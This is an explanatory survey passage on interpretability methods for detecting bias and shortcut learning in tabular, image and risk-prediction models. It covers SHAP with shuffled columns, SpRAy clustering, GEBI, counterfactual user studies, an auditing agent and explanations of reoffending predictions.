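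People can deliberately build models whose bias such explanations miss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their model to prove a point, so it doesn't show how often models trained in the ordinary way behave like this.

### Shuffling the columns first

The remedy is to look at attributions across the extended support, which includes the impossible inputs. The extended support is the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately, whether or not those values ever occur together. For the ring, this is the enclosing square. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a model ignores a feature everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP attribution is zero at every point there.

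One direction is easy, since changing a feature that the model ignores never changes its output. For the other, they split the attribution into two parts, $\phi_1 = A f - B f$. With two features,

$$A f = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1,x_2) + E f(x_1,X_2)\big], \qquad B f = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E f(X_1,x_2) + E f(X_1,X_2)\big].$$

$B f$ doesn't depend on the instance's value of feature 1. If the attribution is zero everywhere, $A f$ equals $B f$, so $A f$ doesn't depend on feature 1 either. The hard part of the proof is showing that $A$ is invertible, meaning that $f$ can be recovered from $A f$ without bringing feature 1 back in. Then $f$ doesn't depend on feature 1 either. This argument fails if the attribution is known to be zero only on the ring, because the averages in $A f$ and $B f$ include points off the ring.

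An analyst can sample from the extended support by shuffling each column of the data table separately. Every column keeps the same values, but the links between columns disappear, so a 20-year-old may have 30 years of work experience. The analyst then runs the unmodified SHAP software on the shuffled table and averages the absolute attributions as usual.

Attributions are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a result for small ones. Suppose the model has $d$ features and its output lies between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute attribution on the extended distribution, which has the same values but independent columns, is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

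$$E\big[(f - g)^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the average is over that same distribution. With 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the mean squared difference is below 0.01, so $g$ is typically within about 0.1 of the original model. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP attributions, with an extra term for sampling error.

The bound is weak when there are many features. A function that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model with outputs between 0 and 1, so the theorem adds nothing unless $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. This requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.0025 for 10 features and below 0.000025 for 100, which is far smaller than the bars people usually dismiss as short.

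The bound also applies to the average over all shuffled rows, most of which may be impossible. If only 5% of them resembled real people, the mean squared difference for those rows could be 20 times the bound. A long bar after shuffling doesn't prove the feature matters in practice, because the model might use it only for combinations of values that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling to people who already use averaged SHAP attributions to choose which features to drop, but they say better methods exist for this.

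Even an averaged SHAP value of exactly zero on the extended support only rules out direct use of a feature. A lending model that ignores the column for sex can still rely on a proxy, such as an occupation held mostly by women. Shuffling makes the proxy harder to notice because it removes the link between occupation and sex from the table.

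## Grouping similar explanations to find shortcuts in image classifiers

Averaging attributions works for the columns of a table but not for pixels, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, averaged a network's attribution maps for ships and found only that the centre of the image mattered most. The individual maps showed that the wheelhouse mattered most for some ships and the sails or the bow for others.

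An average map can still reveal a shortcut (a spurious feature that the model relies on) if the shortcut is always in the same place. Another classifier's average map for horse photographs was bright in the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag. But an average can't show how many photographs the classifier identifies using that corner, or whether it also has other ways to identify a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a method they called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to group the maps before looking at them.

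### How SpRAy forms the groups

SpRAy first computes an attribution map for every image in one category. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is neuron $j$'s share, and $z_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$. If a neuron with a share of 0.8 received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, 0.6 of its share goes to the first and 0.2 to the second. The pixels' attributions add up to the model's output.

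SpRAy then shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the attributions in each cell. This speeds up the comparison and gives maps of different shapes the same size. Grids from 5-by-5 to 50-by-50 gave much the same results.

Next, it builds a graph by linking each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 7 for 1,000 maps. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ lists each map's number of links along its diagonal. If we give each map a number $x_i$, then

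$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

This sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the graph has two separate pieces, each can have its own number, so there are two independent ways to make the sum zero. The eigenvalues of $L$ are the values of this sum for a set of independent patterns of numbers, each scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of separate pieces.

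Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so SpRAy looks for a jump in the eigenvalues instead of counting exact zeros. Suppose six maps form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump after the second value, called the eigengap, still indicates two clusters.

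A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors that correspond to the eigenvalues to assign each map to a cluster. Finally, the analyst looks at the maps and photographs in each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

### The copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object categories. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises local patterns in an image. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

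The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse attribution maps suggested four clusters. The attribution fell on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other features of riding competitions in another. In the remaining two, it fell on a copyright tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide ones in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't reveal the tag because it covers only a few pixels.

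A cluster shows that some explanations are alike, but not whether the tag changed the prediction. The researchers tested this directly by editing images, though only a few. The classifier no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it detected a horse when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

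The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane result is stronger evidence because SpRAy found something the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand. The neural network needed square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges, which often left plain blue strips above and below a plane in flight. SpRAy found a small cluster of photographs with high attributions on these strips.

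They then made the images square in five other ways, all of which lowered the average "aeroplane" score on photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, but noisy borders are so unusual that they might disrupt any prediction. Comparing plain strips of different colours is fairer, and sky blue lowered the score much less than random colours did. On photographs of other objects, plain strips raised the "aeroplane" score, especially when they were at the top and bottom.

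### Adding a black frame to skin photographs

SpRAy groups maps by where the attributions fall, without considering what the photograph shows there. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) points out that this can mix up different causes. A skin photograph with a ruler along the bottom and one with an unusual structure at the bottom of the lesion could fall into the same cluster.

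GEBI (Global Explanations for Bias Identification) groups images and maps together. It reduces each image to 10 numbers and each map to 20, using Isomap, an algorithm that tries to preserve the distances between similar examples. It then joins the two lists and clusters the results. The analyst guesses what might be biasing the model, adds it to other images and measures how the predictions change.

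They applied GEBI to a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with an AUC of 0.869. There was already reason to suspect the data, because in an earlier study a network trained on photographs with every lesion blacked out still reached an AUC above 0.73.

GEBI produced four clusters: dark lesions with a clear border, lesions with a lot of texture, photographs with black frames, and pale lesions with rulers, single hairs or blue markings. Mikołajczyk and colleagues then added a black frame, a ruler or a red circle to the photographs. These are the changes in the network's score, in percentage points:

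| Added feature | Average, benign | Average, malignant | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

Inserting the frame raised the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228 out of 884, even though it usually didn't cover any of the lesion. The ruler had no more effect on average than the red circle, so there is little sign that the network treats rulers specially. The clusters had suggested both frames and rulers as possible shortcuts, and only the insertion test showed which of them had a large effect.

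The test measures how the network responds to an added frame, but how many mistakes frames cause in practice also depends on how many photographs have them. A black frame changes far more pixels than a thin ruler does. Adding a frame of another colour would have helped show whether the network responds to black frames in particular or to any large change at the edges.

### What the analyst has to supply

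Someone has to decide how many clusters to look for. Mikołajczyk and colleagues chose four after experimenting. When they ran SpRAy on the same photographs, also with four clusters, two of the clusters contained only 14 and 4 images. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the eigengap, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, notes that they read it by hand. The extension also relies on visual inspection of a two-dimensional plot that places similar maps close together.

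The analyst also has to decide what a cluster means and whether it is a problem. The Fisher vector classifier identified boats mainly by the water around them. Water is a good clue in most photographs of boats, so a cluster of maps highlighting it doesn't show whether the classifier will fail. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane, but someone had to know that boats can be on land to think of testing this. Deciding whether relying on snow is a problem in the wolf-or-husky test takes the same kind of judgement.

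Small clusters are especially hard to find. If each map is linked to its 7 nearest neighbours, a group of 7 or fewer can't form a separate piece of the graph, because each member has at most 6 others in the group to link to. Larger groups can also be missed if their maps differ too much from one another. But some rare patterns do stand out. For example, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports an outlying cluster of medical images that showed a pacemaker.

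Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on shortcuts they had planted. Each dataset had 1,000 images in two equal classes. In the version shown below, the shortcut pointed to the correct class in 98% of the images, which left 10 exceptions per class. SpRAy's task was to separate those exceptions from the rest.

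| Class | Planted shortcut | Images SpRAy labelled as exceptions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark squares | Background brightness | 10 | 10 |
| Bright squares | Background brightness | 11 | 9 |
| Faces not smiling | Strength of a watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling faces | Strength of a watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Healthy tissue | Hospital's colour tint | No usable groups | – |
| Cancerous tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 11 | 8 |
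| Blond or not blond | Sex | No usable groups | – |

SpRAy worked well for background brightness but failed completely for sex, which shows in many parts of a face. The watermark results look worse than the original result for the copyright tag, but the task was harder because every face had a watermark and only its faintness varied, whereas the tag was either present or absent.

To get even these results, Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They also tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

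SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature nobody had planted. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class, and it often sorted the blond and non-blond faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures because they needed labels for the planted shortcut. An analyst looking for unknown flaws might find these groupings useful, but would still have to test whether the features behind them affect the predictions.

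### Starting from a suspected shortcut

In a newer method, the analyst must first name the suspected shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the model under test with two others. The reference model learns the same task from data in which the shortcut and the label are roughly unrelated. The attribute model learns to predict the shortcut itself, such as a patient's sex.

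For each image, the method ranks the regions by their attributions from each model. It then removes the part of the tested model's ranking, and of the attribute model's, that the reference model's ranking can predict. If what remains is similar, the tested model may be using regions that reveal the patient's sex but aren't needed for the task. The shortcut score is the correlation between the two remainders:

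$$\rho = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} a_i\, b_i$$

$R$ is the number of regions, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the standardised remainders for region $i$. The positive terms form a map of the shortcut. A similar calculation with the reference and attribute models swapped gives a map of the regions needed for the task. On either map, $a_i b_i$ is also positive when both models rank a region lower than expected, so a bright region on the shortcut map isn't always one that the model relied on.

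An earlier paper, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), combined the rankings over a whole dataset. Unlike SpRAy, its method can be used to test whether the agreement between models could be due to chance, but it can merge several different patterns into one. Achara and colleagues keep the maps for each image separate and describe each image as a mixture of eight typical patterns.

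They also use the patterns to decide which images to check. An image that is 70% one pattern with a 40% error rate and 30% another with a 10% error rate gets a risk score of 0.31 (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1). They estimated the error rates on half of the test images and ranked the other half by risk score. The riskiest 20% contained far more than 20% of the mistakes.

Finally, they tried to correct the models without retraining them. They weakened the internal signals from shortcut regions and strengthened those from task regions, then recalculated the maps and weakened the shortcut regions four more times. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups, in percentage points, for a type of network called a vision transformer:

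| Task | Planted shortcut | Before | After | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Sex | 23.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 36.9 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Land bird or waterbird | Background | 41.6 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tumour in tissue | Medical centre | 31.6 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Melanoma or mole | Source of the image | 38.2 | 31.7 | 14 |

The gap narrowed by 6.5 to 20.3 points, while overall accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Using each image's own maps instead of the group maps narrowed the gap less on every dataset, by 1.1 to 12.6 points. This is some evidence that grouping similar explanations removes noise from the individual ones.

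The correction worked least well for the medical centre and the image source, probably because differences in staining, colour and resolution affect the whole image. The reference model had a smaller gap than the corrected model on all five tasks. Anyone with enough balanced data to use this method could therefore deploy the reference model instead, so the method is most useful for auditing a model that the analyst can't replace.

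## Can people name a planted bias in an image model?

SpRAy sorts attribution maps into groups, but an analyst still has to look at each group and work out what the model relies on. Several experiments have tested whether people can do this for a model with a planted bias.

Experiments that use photographs are hard to interpret because people bring their own knowledge to the images. If they can guess a bias from that knowledge, their answers are little evidence of whether the explanation helped. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, mention an earlier study in which some participants began reasoning about horse-riding equipment, apparently because they knew more about horses than others. In the wolf-or-husky test, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow before they had seen an explanation.

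### Animals that nobody has seen before

Two4Two is a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks. Four in a row make the spine, and two at each end make the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. Researchers can separately control the animal's colour, posture and position in the image, the background colour, and the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres).

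Participants have no preconceptions about how a classifier should recognise a Peeky. They all start with the same knowledge and can learn to tell the animals apart in a few minutes. The images also avoid a problem with pasting real objects onto new backgrounds, where combinations such as a dog in a bamboo forest look odd enough to make people suspect the background.

A test with invented animals may underestimate experts because it gives them no chance to use what they know about the subject. Real auditors do use such knowledge. The team that examined the hospital admissions model, for example, understood its leak because they knew when doctors recorded a diagnosis.

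To plant a bias, researchers make the legs ambiguous in some images and link another attribute, such as colour, to the type of animal. The classifier can then improve its accuracy by using that attribute.

Schuessler and colleagues tested this with 30 people who had an academic degree and some mathematical education. Participants studied a grid of 150 images, arranged in five columns from confident "Stretchy" predictions to confident "Peeky" ones. They then rated how plausible it was that the model used various patterns. Most (83%) correctly said that it used the legs, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. For two patterns that the model didn't use, 90% and 83% of participants correctly rejected them. The researchers wanted biases that about half of the participants would miss, so that explanations could improve on the image grid.

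### Measuring what the model uses

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used the same animals in a larger experiment. Leg position ranged from 0 (fully inwards) to 1 (fully outwards). Between 0.48 and 0.52, the two animals were equally common, so the legs gave no clue to the right answer.

In that narrow range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The link between colour and animal gradually disappeared further from that range. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones, but block shape gave no information when the legs were ambiguous. Colour could therefore improve the classifier's accuracy, while shape added nothing to what the legs already showed. Background and posture had no link to the type of animal.

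To check which patterns the classifier used, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's score. The score is a logit, which is positive for one animal, negative for the other, and further from zero when the classifier is more confident.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in score | $R^2$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
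| Legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the score change that a straight-line relationship with the attribute change explains. It distinguishes a bias from instability. Bending an animal flipped the prediction almost as often as changing its blocks, but in no consistent direction. So a participant could reasonably have called posture relevant, although the researchers counted that answer as wrong.

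### Three displays of one classifier

Each participant saw one of three displays, all of which had 50 images in a grid of the same size. The baseline display showed ordinary images, without explanations, in five columns sorted by the classifier's score. The column labels ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.

The counterfactual display showed how an animal would have to change for the classifier to change its mind. This was possible because the classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image. If $z = \varphi(x)$ are the features of image $x$, the score is $f(x) = w^\top z + b$. Moving the features along $w$ and converting them back gives a new image:

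$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \alpha\, w^\top w.$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the new score exactly. If $w^\top w$ is 4, a step of −1 takes the score from 2 to −2. Each row of the grid showed one animal at five scores, so people could see what changed along the row.

The third display showed concepts, which are patterns that an algorithm finds in a network's internal activity across many images. The researchers extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most with the score, though the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Participants saw example images for each concept, with the matching regions highlighted.

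Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. They expected counterfactuals to beat the baseline, and concepts to do worse because highlighting a region can't separate an animal's colour from its shape.

The researchers recruited people with academic degrees on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. Participants watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their assigned display. The videos' examples used different biases from those in the real test. Anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave. The researchers removed 145 people through automatic checks like this one and replaced them until 240 had finished, 80 for each display.

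Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier and explained their answers in writing. After reading the explanations, the researchers removed another 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the task. Of these, 9 had seen the baseline, 18 the counterfactuals and 21 the concepts. If a confusing display caused some of the misunderstandings, removing those people made that display look better than it was.

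### What people found

This table shows the share of correct answers from the remaining 192 people:

| Display | People | All | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

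Counterfactuals didn't do significantly better than sorted images overall. They helped more people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but also led more people to think the background did. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons.

The group that scored 59% on colour wasn't answering at random, since only 4% of them called the background relevant. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given about 50%. An earlier group of 43 people who saw sorted images scored 49% on colour.

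The gain on colour and the loss on background may have the same cause. Compared with sorted images, counterfactuals raised the share of people who called the animal's colour relevant by 23 percentage points, and the share who called the background relevant by 17. They barely changed the answers about shape and posture. People seem to have become better at noticing changes of colour, whether or not those changes mattered.

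The background changed slightly in the counterfactual images. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure each attribute and found an average change of 0.045 for the background, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.624 for its shape. Of the 21 people who mentioned a change in the background, 12 decided it was relevant, which probably accounts for nearly all the 13 wrong answers. The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to an attribute's importance, because shape changed more than colour even though the classifier relied less on shape.

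People who saw concepts did worse than chance on every attribute. If they had only been confused, they would have scored about 50%, so the display must have led them to wrong answers. About 81% called the background relevant, and more than half called the legs irrelevant. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. One participant wanted to see only the legs and the end of the spine highlighted, but the highlighting covered at least the whole animal in every image.

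Some people rejected colour because they had seen both blue and pink animals of each type. Most of those who expected a rule to hold for every image missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of probability. One wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour". Training people to look for tendencies might help as much as changing the display.

### Why sorted images are a strong baseline

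The sorted grid aggregates predictions without explaining any of them. It needs only the images and the model's scores, so anyone who can run a model can make one. If an overview interface is no better than the grid at helping people name the planted bias, its explanations have added little, even if people learn a lot from the display as a whole.

Many studies use a weaker baseline, in which the control group sees a few images in random order. That group has less information and has to find the pattern without help. Sixt and colleagues gave every group 50 images and arranged the baseline so that people could compare confident predictions with uncertain ones. In the baseline group, 51 people used the classifier's certainty in their written reasoning.

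This puzzled fourteen people when an animal's legs were clearly in or out but its prediction was marked "unsure". Such images may have been the most useful, since another attribute could have been pulling the score the other way.

But a sorted grid only works if people can see the attribute, and a pattern that affects one image in a hundred may not appear among 50 images. The researchers also named the five attributes, so participants didn't have to think of colour themselves. Someone who called all five relevant would have scored 60%.

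### Knowing about a bias and accepting it

Sixt and colleagues considered asking whether the classifier was fit for deployment, but decided against it because people in their pilot studies called a model fit even when they knew it was biased. They give no figures for how often this happened, but some participants in the house-price study did much the same.

If the pilots used Peekies and Stretchies, accepting the bias was not unreasonable, because colour helped identify ambiguous animals and a mistake would harm nobody.

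### Would you sell this dog classifier?

Adebayo and colleagues studied a similar question in 2020 by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps. They came from a university mailing list, and over 80% had some experience with machine learning.

One test used a sound model. Another used a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The other three used a model trained on random labels, a model with its last layer reset, and a sound model applied to breeds that were not in its training data.

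People firmly rejected the model in those three tests, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely mentioned the attribution maps. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge, and the mean ratings depended on the type of map:

| Attribution map | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

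Nobody saw the models without maps, so the strange backgrounds in the photographs may have given the flaw away by themselves.

Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on predicted labels in a task they know nothing about. Most people can see that a model has mistaken a pug for a beagle, but few can check a diagnosis from an X-ray.

### Signals that people don't know to look for

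In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues separated two tasks that earlier experiments had often mixed. One is to confirm that a model relies on a signal you already suspect. The other is to find one you haven't thought of.

Researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images of one class. In hand X-rays, the signal marked children who hadn't reached puberty. The researchers then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

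To test whether the maps could confirm a suspected bias, they compared the flawed model's maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so even someone who suspected the blur would have learned little from the maps.

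To test whether the maps could reveal an unknown signal, the researchers compared the flawed model's maps with a sound model's maps on X-rays without the signal. High similarity would mean that the flawed model's maps looked normal. When the signal was a tag, one method had a similarity score of 0.75, but the other three scored 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps did differ. The researchers still concluded that the maps failed to reveal the unknown signal. This is reasonable because an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag, even if the map looks strange.

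The other two kinds of explanation tested have the same problem. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept, but the user has to choose the concept and collect examples of it. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction. This can reveal that the model links tagged images to each other, but only if the user starts with a tagged image.

Explaining every image removes part of this difficulty, because the tagged images will be somewhere in the display. If 1% of images have a tag, a person who looks at 20 random explanations has only an 18% chance of seeing one:

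$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

It takes about 300 explanations to raise the chance to 95%. Grouping similar explanations could bring the tagged images together, as SpRAy did with the copyright tag on horse photographs, but only if the grouping picks up the signal. Adebayo and colleagues tried cutting images into segments, the first step of a method that finds concepts automatically. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

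They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were told that a dog-breed model might rely on spurious signals and others were not. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
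| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation worked for people who hadn't been warned, because a rating of 3 doesn't count as rejecting the model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed model.

The ratings in the table are a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one. People who saw any of the three types of explanation also rated the flawed model significantly lower than those who saw only predictions. For influential training images, this may only reflect general distrust, since people who saw them also gave the sound model a 3. A warning without an explanation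 didn't help people reject the flawed model.

These are trust ratings, so they don't show how many people identified the signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this. A good score would show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people would notice it.

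### When the explanation shows the flaw

Experts can miss a problem even when the explanation points to it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw descriptions of the patients and predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

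The biased models seriously lowered the clinicians' accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this didn't help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. The study measured diagnoses, so some clinicians may have noticed the odd highlights and followed the prediction anyway.

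### Letting an AI agent search for the bias

Many methods for detecting bias in medical images also depend on knowing the bias beforehand, as Sourget and colleagues note. A newer method, described by Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, avoids this by using an AI agent that proposes an attribute the model may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and checks how the model's score changes. The test therefore doesn't depend on finding a suitable existing image.

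When the agent reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ enough, it looks for what it missed and tries again, up to ten times. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted bias. One was a bird detector that gave lower scores to birds away from a beach. They made each model by combining an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute, such as the beach, and lowered the score if it was missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better after repeated rounds of checking. The agent also outperformed ten agents that worked independently without this checking, even when the researchers kept only the best of their ten answers.

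Ten more models each had two planted biases. In five of them, the score was high only if both attributes were present, and the agent found both in four. In the other five, either attribute was enough for a high score, and the agent found both in only one. It probably stopped looking once it found an attribute that explained the high scores. This is a serious weakness in an audit because a model can have several independent flaws.

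The agent also has prior knowledge, and it did worse on biases that ran against common associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model behind the agent, Claude Sonnet 3.5, favours familiar hypotheses. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current one would probably do better, but it could still overlook a bias that seems unlikely. Two4Two would be a useful test for such agents because they are unlikely to have strong expectations about a Peeky.

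## Biased lending, exam and reoffending models: how the display changes what people notice

An image model may rely on something nobody thought to look for. But people are already suspicious of a model that recommends loans or predicts crime, because they know it shouldn't treat anyone worse for their sex or race. If an explanation lists sex among the inputs, many will object at once.

People can object to a model without knowing how it works, and the model they object to might give the applicant's sex almost no weight. Another model might never receive the applicant's sex and still discriminate through a proxy, such as the university the applicant attended. Researchers call a bias direct when the model uses the protected trait and indirect when it uses a proxy.

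### Four explanations of a reoffending prediction

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used records from Broward County, Florida, where the news organisation ProPublica had reported that a commercial risk score called COMPAS often overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants. Their own model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Its features were race, age, seriousness of the charge, number of earlier convictions and whether the defendant had juvenile convictions.

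One version of the model was trained on the raw data and another on data altered to reduce the racial bias. The weight for being African American fell from 0.177 to −0.036, and accuracy hardly changed (67.1% and 67.6%).

A weight of 0.177 is small. If the model gives someone exactly a 50% chance of reoffending, adding that weight raises the chance to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.177}} \approx 54.4\%.$$

The researchers counted a case as unfair if changing the defendant's race flipped the model's prediction. They found 23 such cases in the test data. The model's confidence in these cases was never above 54%, so race could flip a prediction only when the model was nearly undecided.

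| Explanation | Scope | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Whole model | Plus or minus signs showing the weight of each feature |
| Demographic | Whole model | For each category, such as an age band, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | One defendant | Changes to the defendant's features that would flip the prediction |
| Case-based | One defendant | The share of identical past defendants with the predicted outcome |

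The participants were 160 crowd workers, about 20 for each combination of model and explanation. Each worker rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction for each of six defendants, including two of the unfair cases.

People rated the model trained on raw data as less fair than the corrected one (p = 0.03), so they were somewhat sensitive to the model-wide bias. The main analysis didn't show that any kind of explanation exposed the bias better than the others. But the two global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair.

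People also rated the unfair cases lower. The gap between these and the other cases was wider with the two local explanations, and significantly wider with sensitivity than with influence (p = 0.02). The overall test of whether the gap depended on the kind of explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

Sensitivity explanations probably did well because they stated the bias outright. A participant might read that a defendant named Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. Someone looking at the influence explanation saw a few symbols next to "race" and had to work out whether the defendant was close enough to the borderline for race to change the prediction.

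Case-based explanations may have lowered the ratings for a different reason, by showing participants weak evidence. The unfair cases were all borderline, so the share of identical defendants with the predicted outcome was often close to half. One participant complained that the software had compared a woman with only 22 others, and that barely half of them had reoffended. That complaint is fair, but it would apply equally to a borderline case in which race played no part, so a participant could give an unfair case a low rating without noticing the racial bias.

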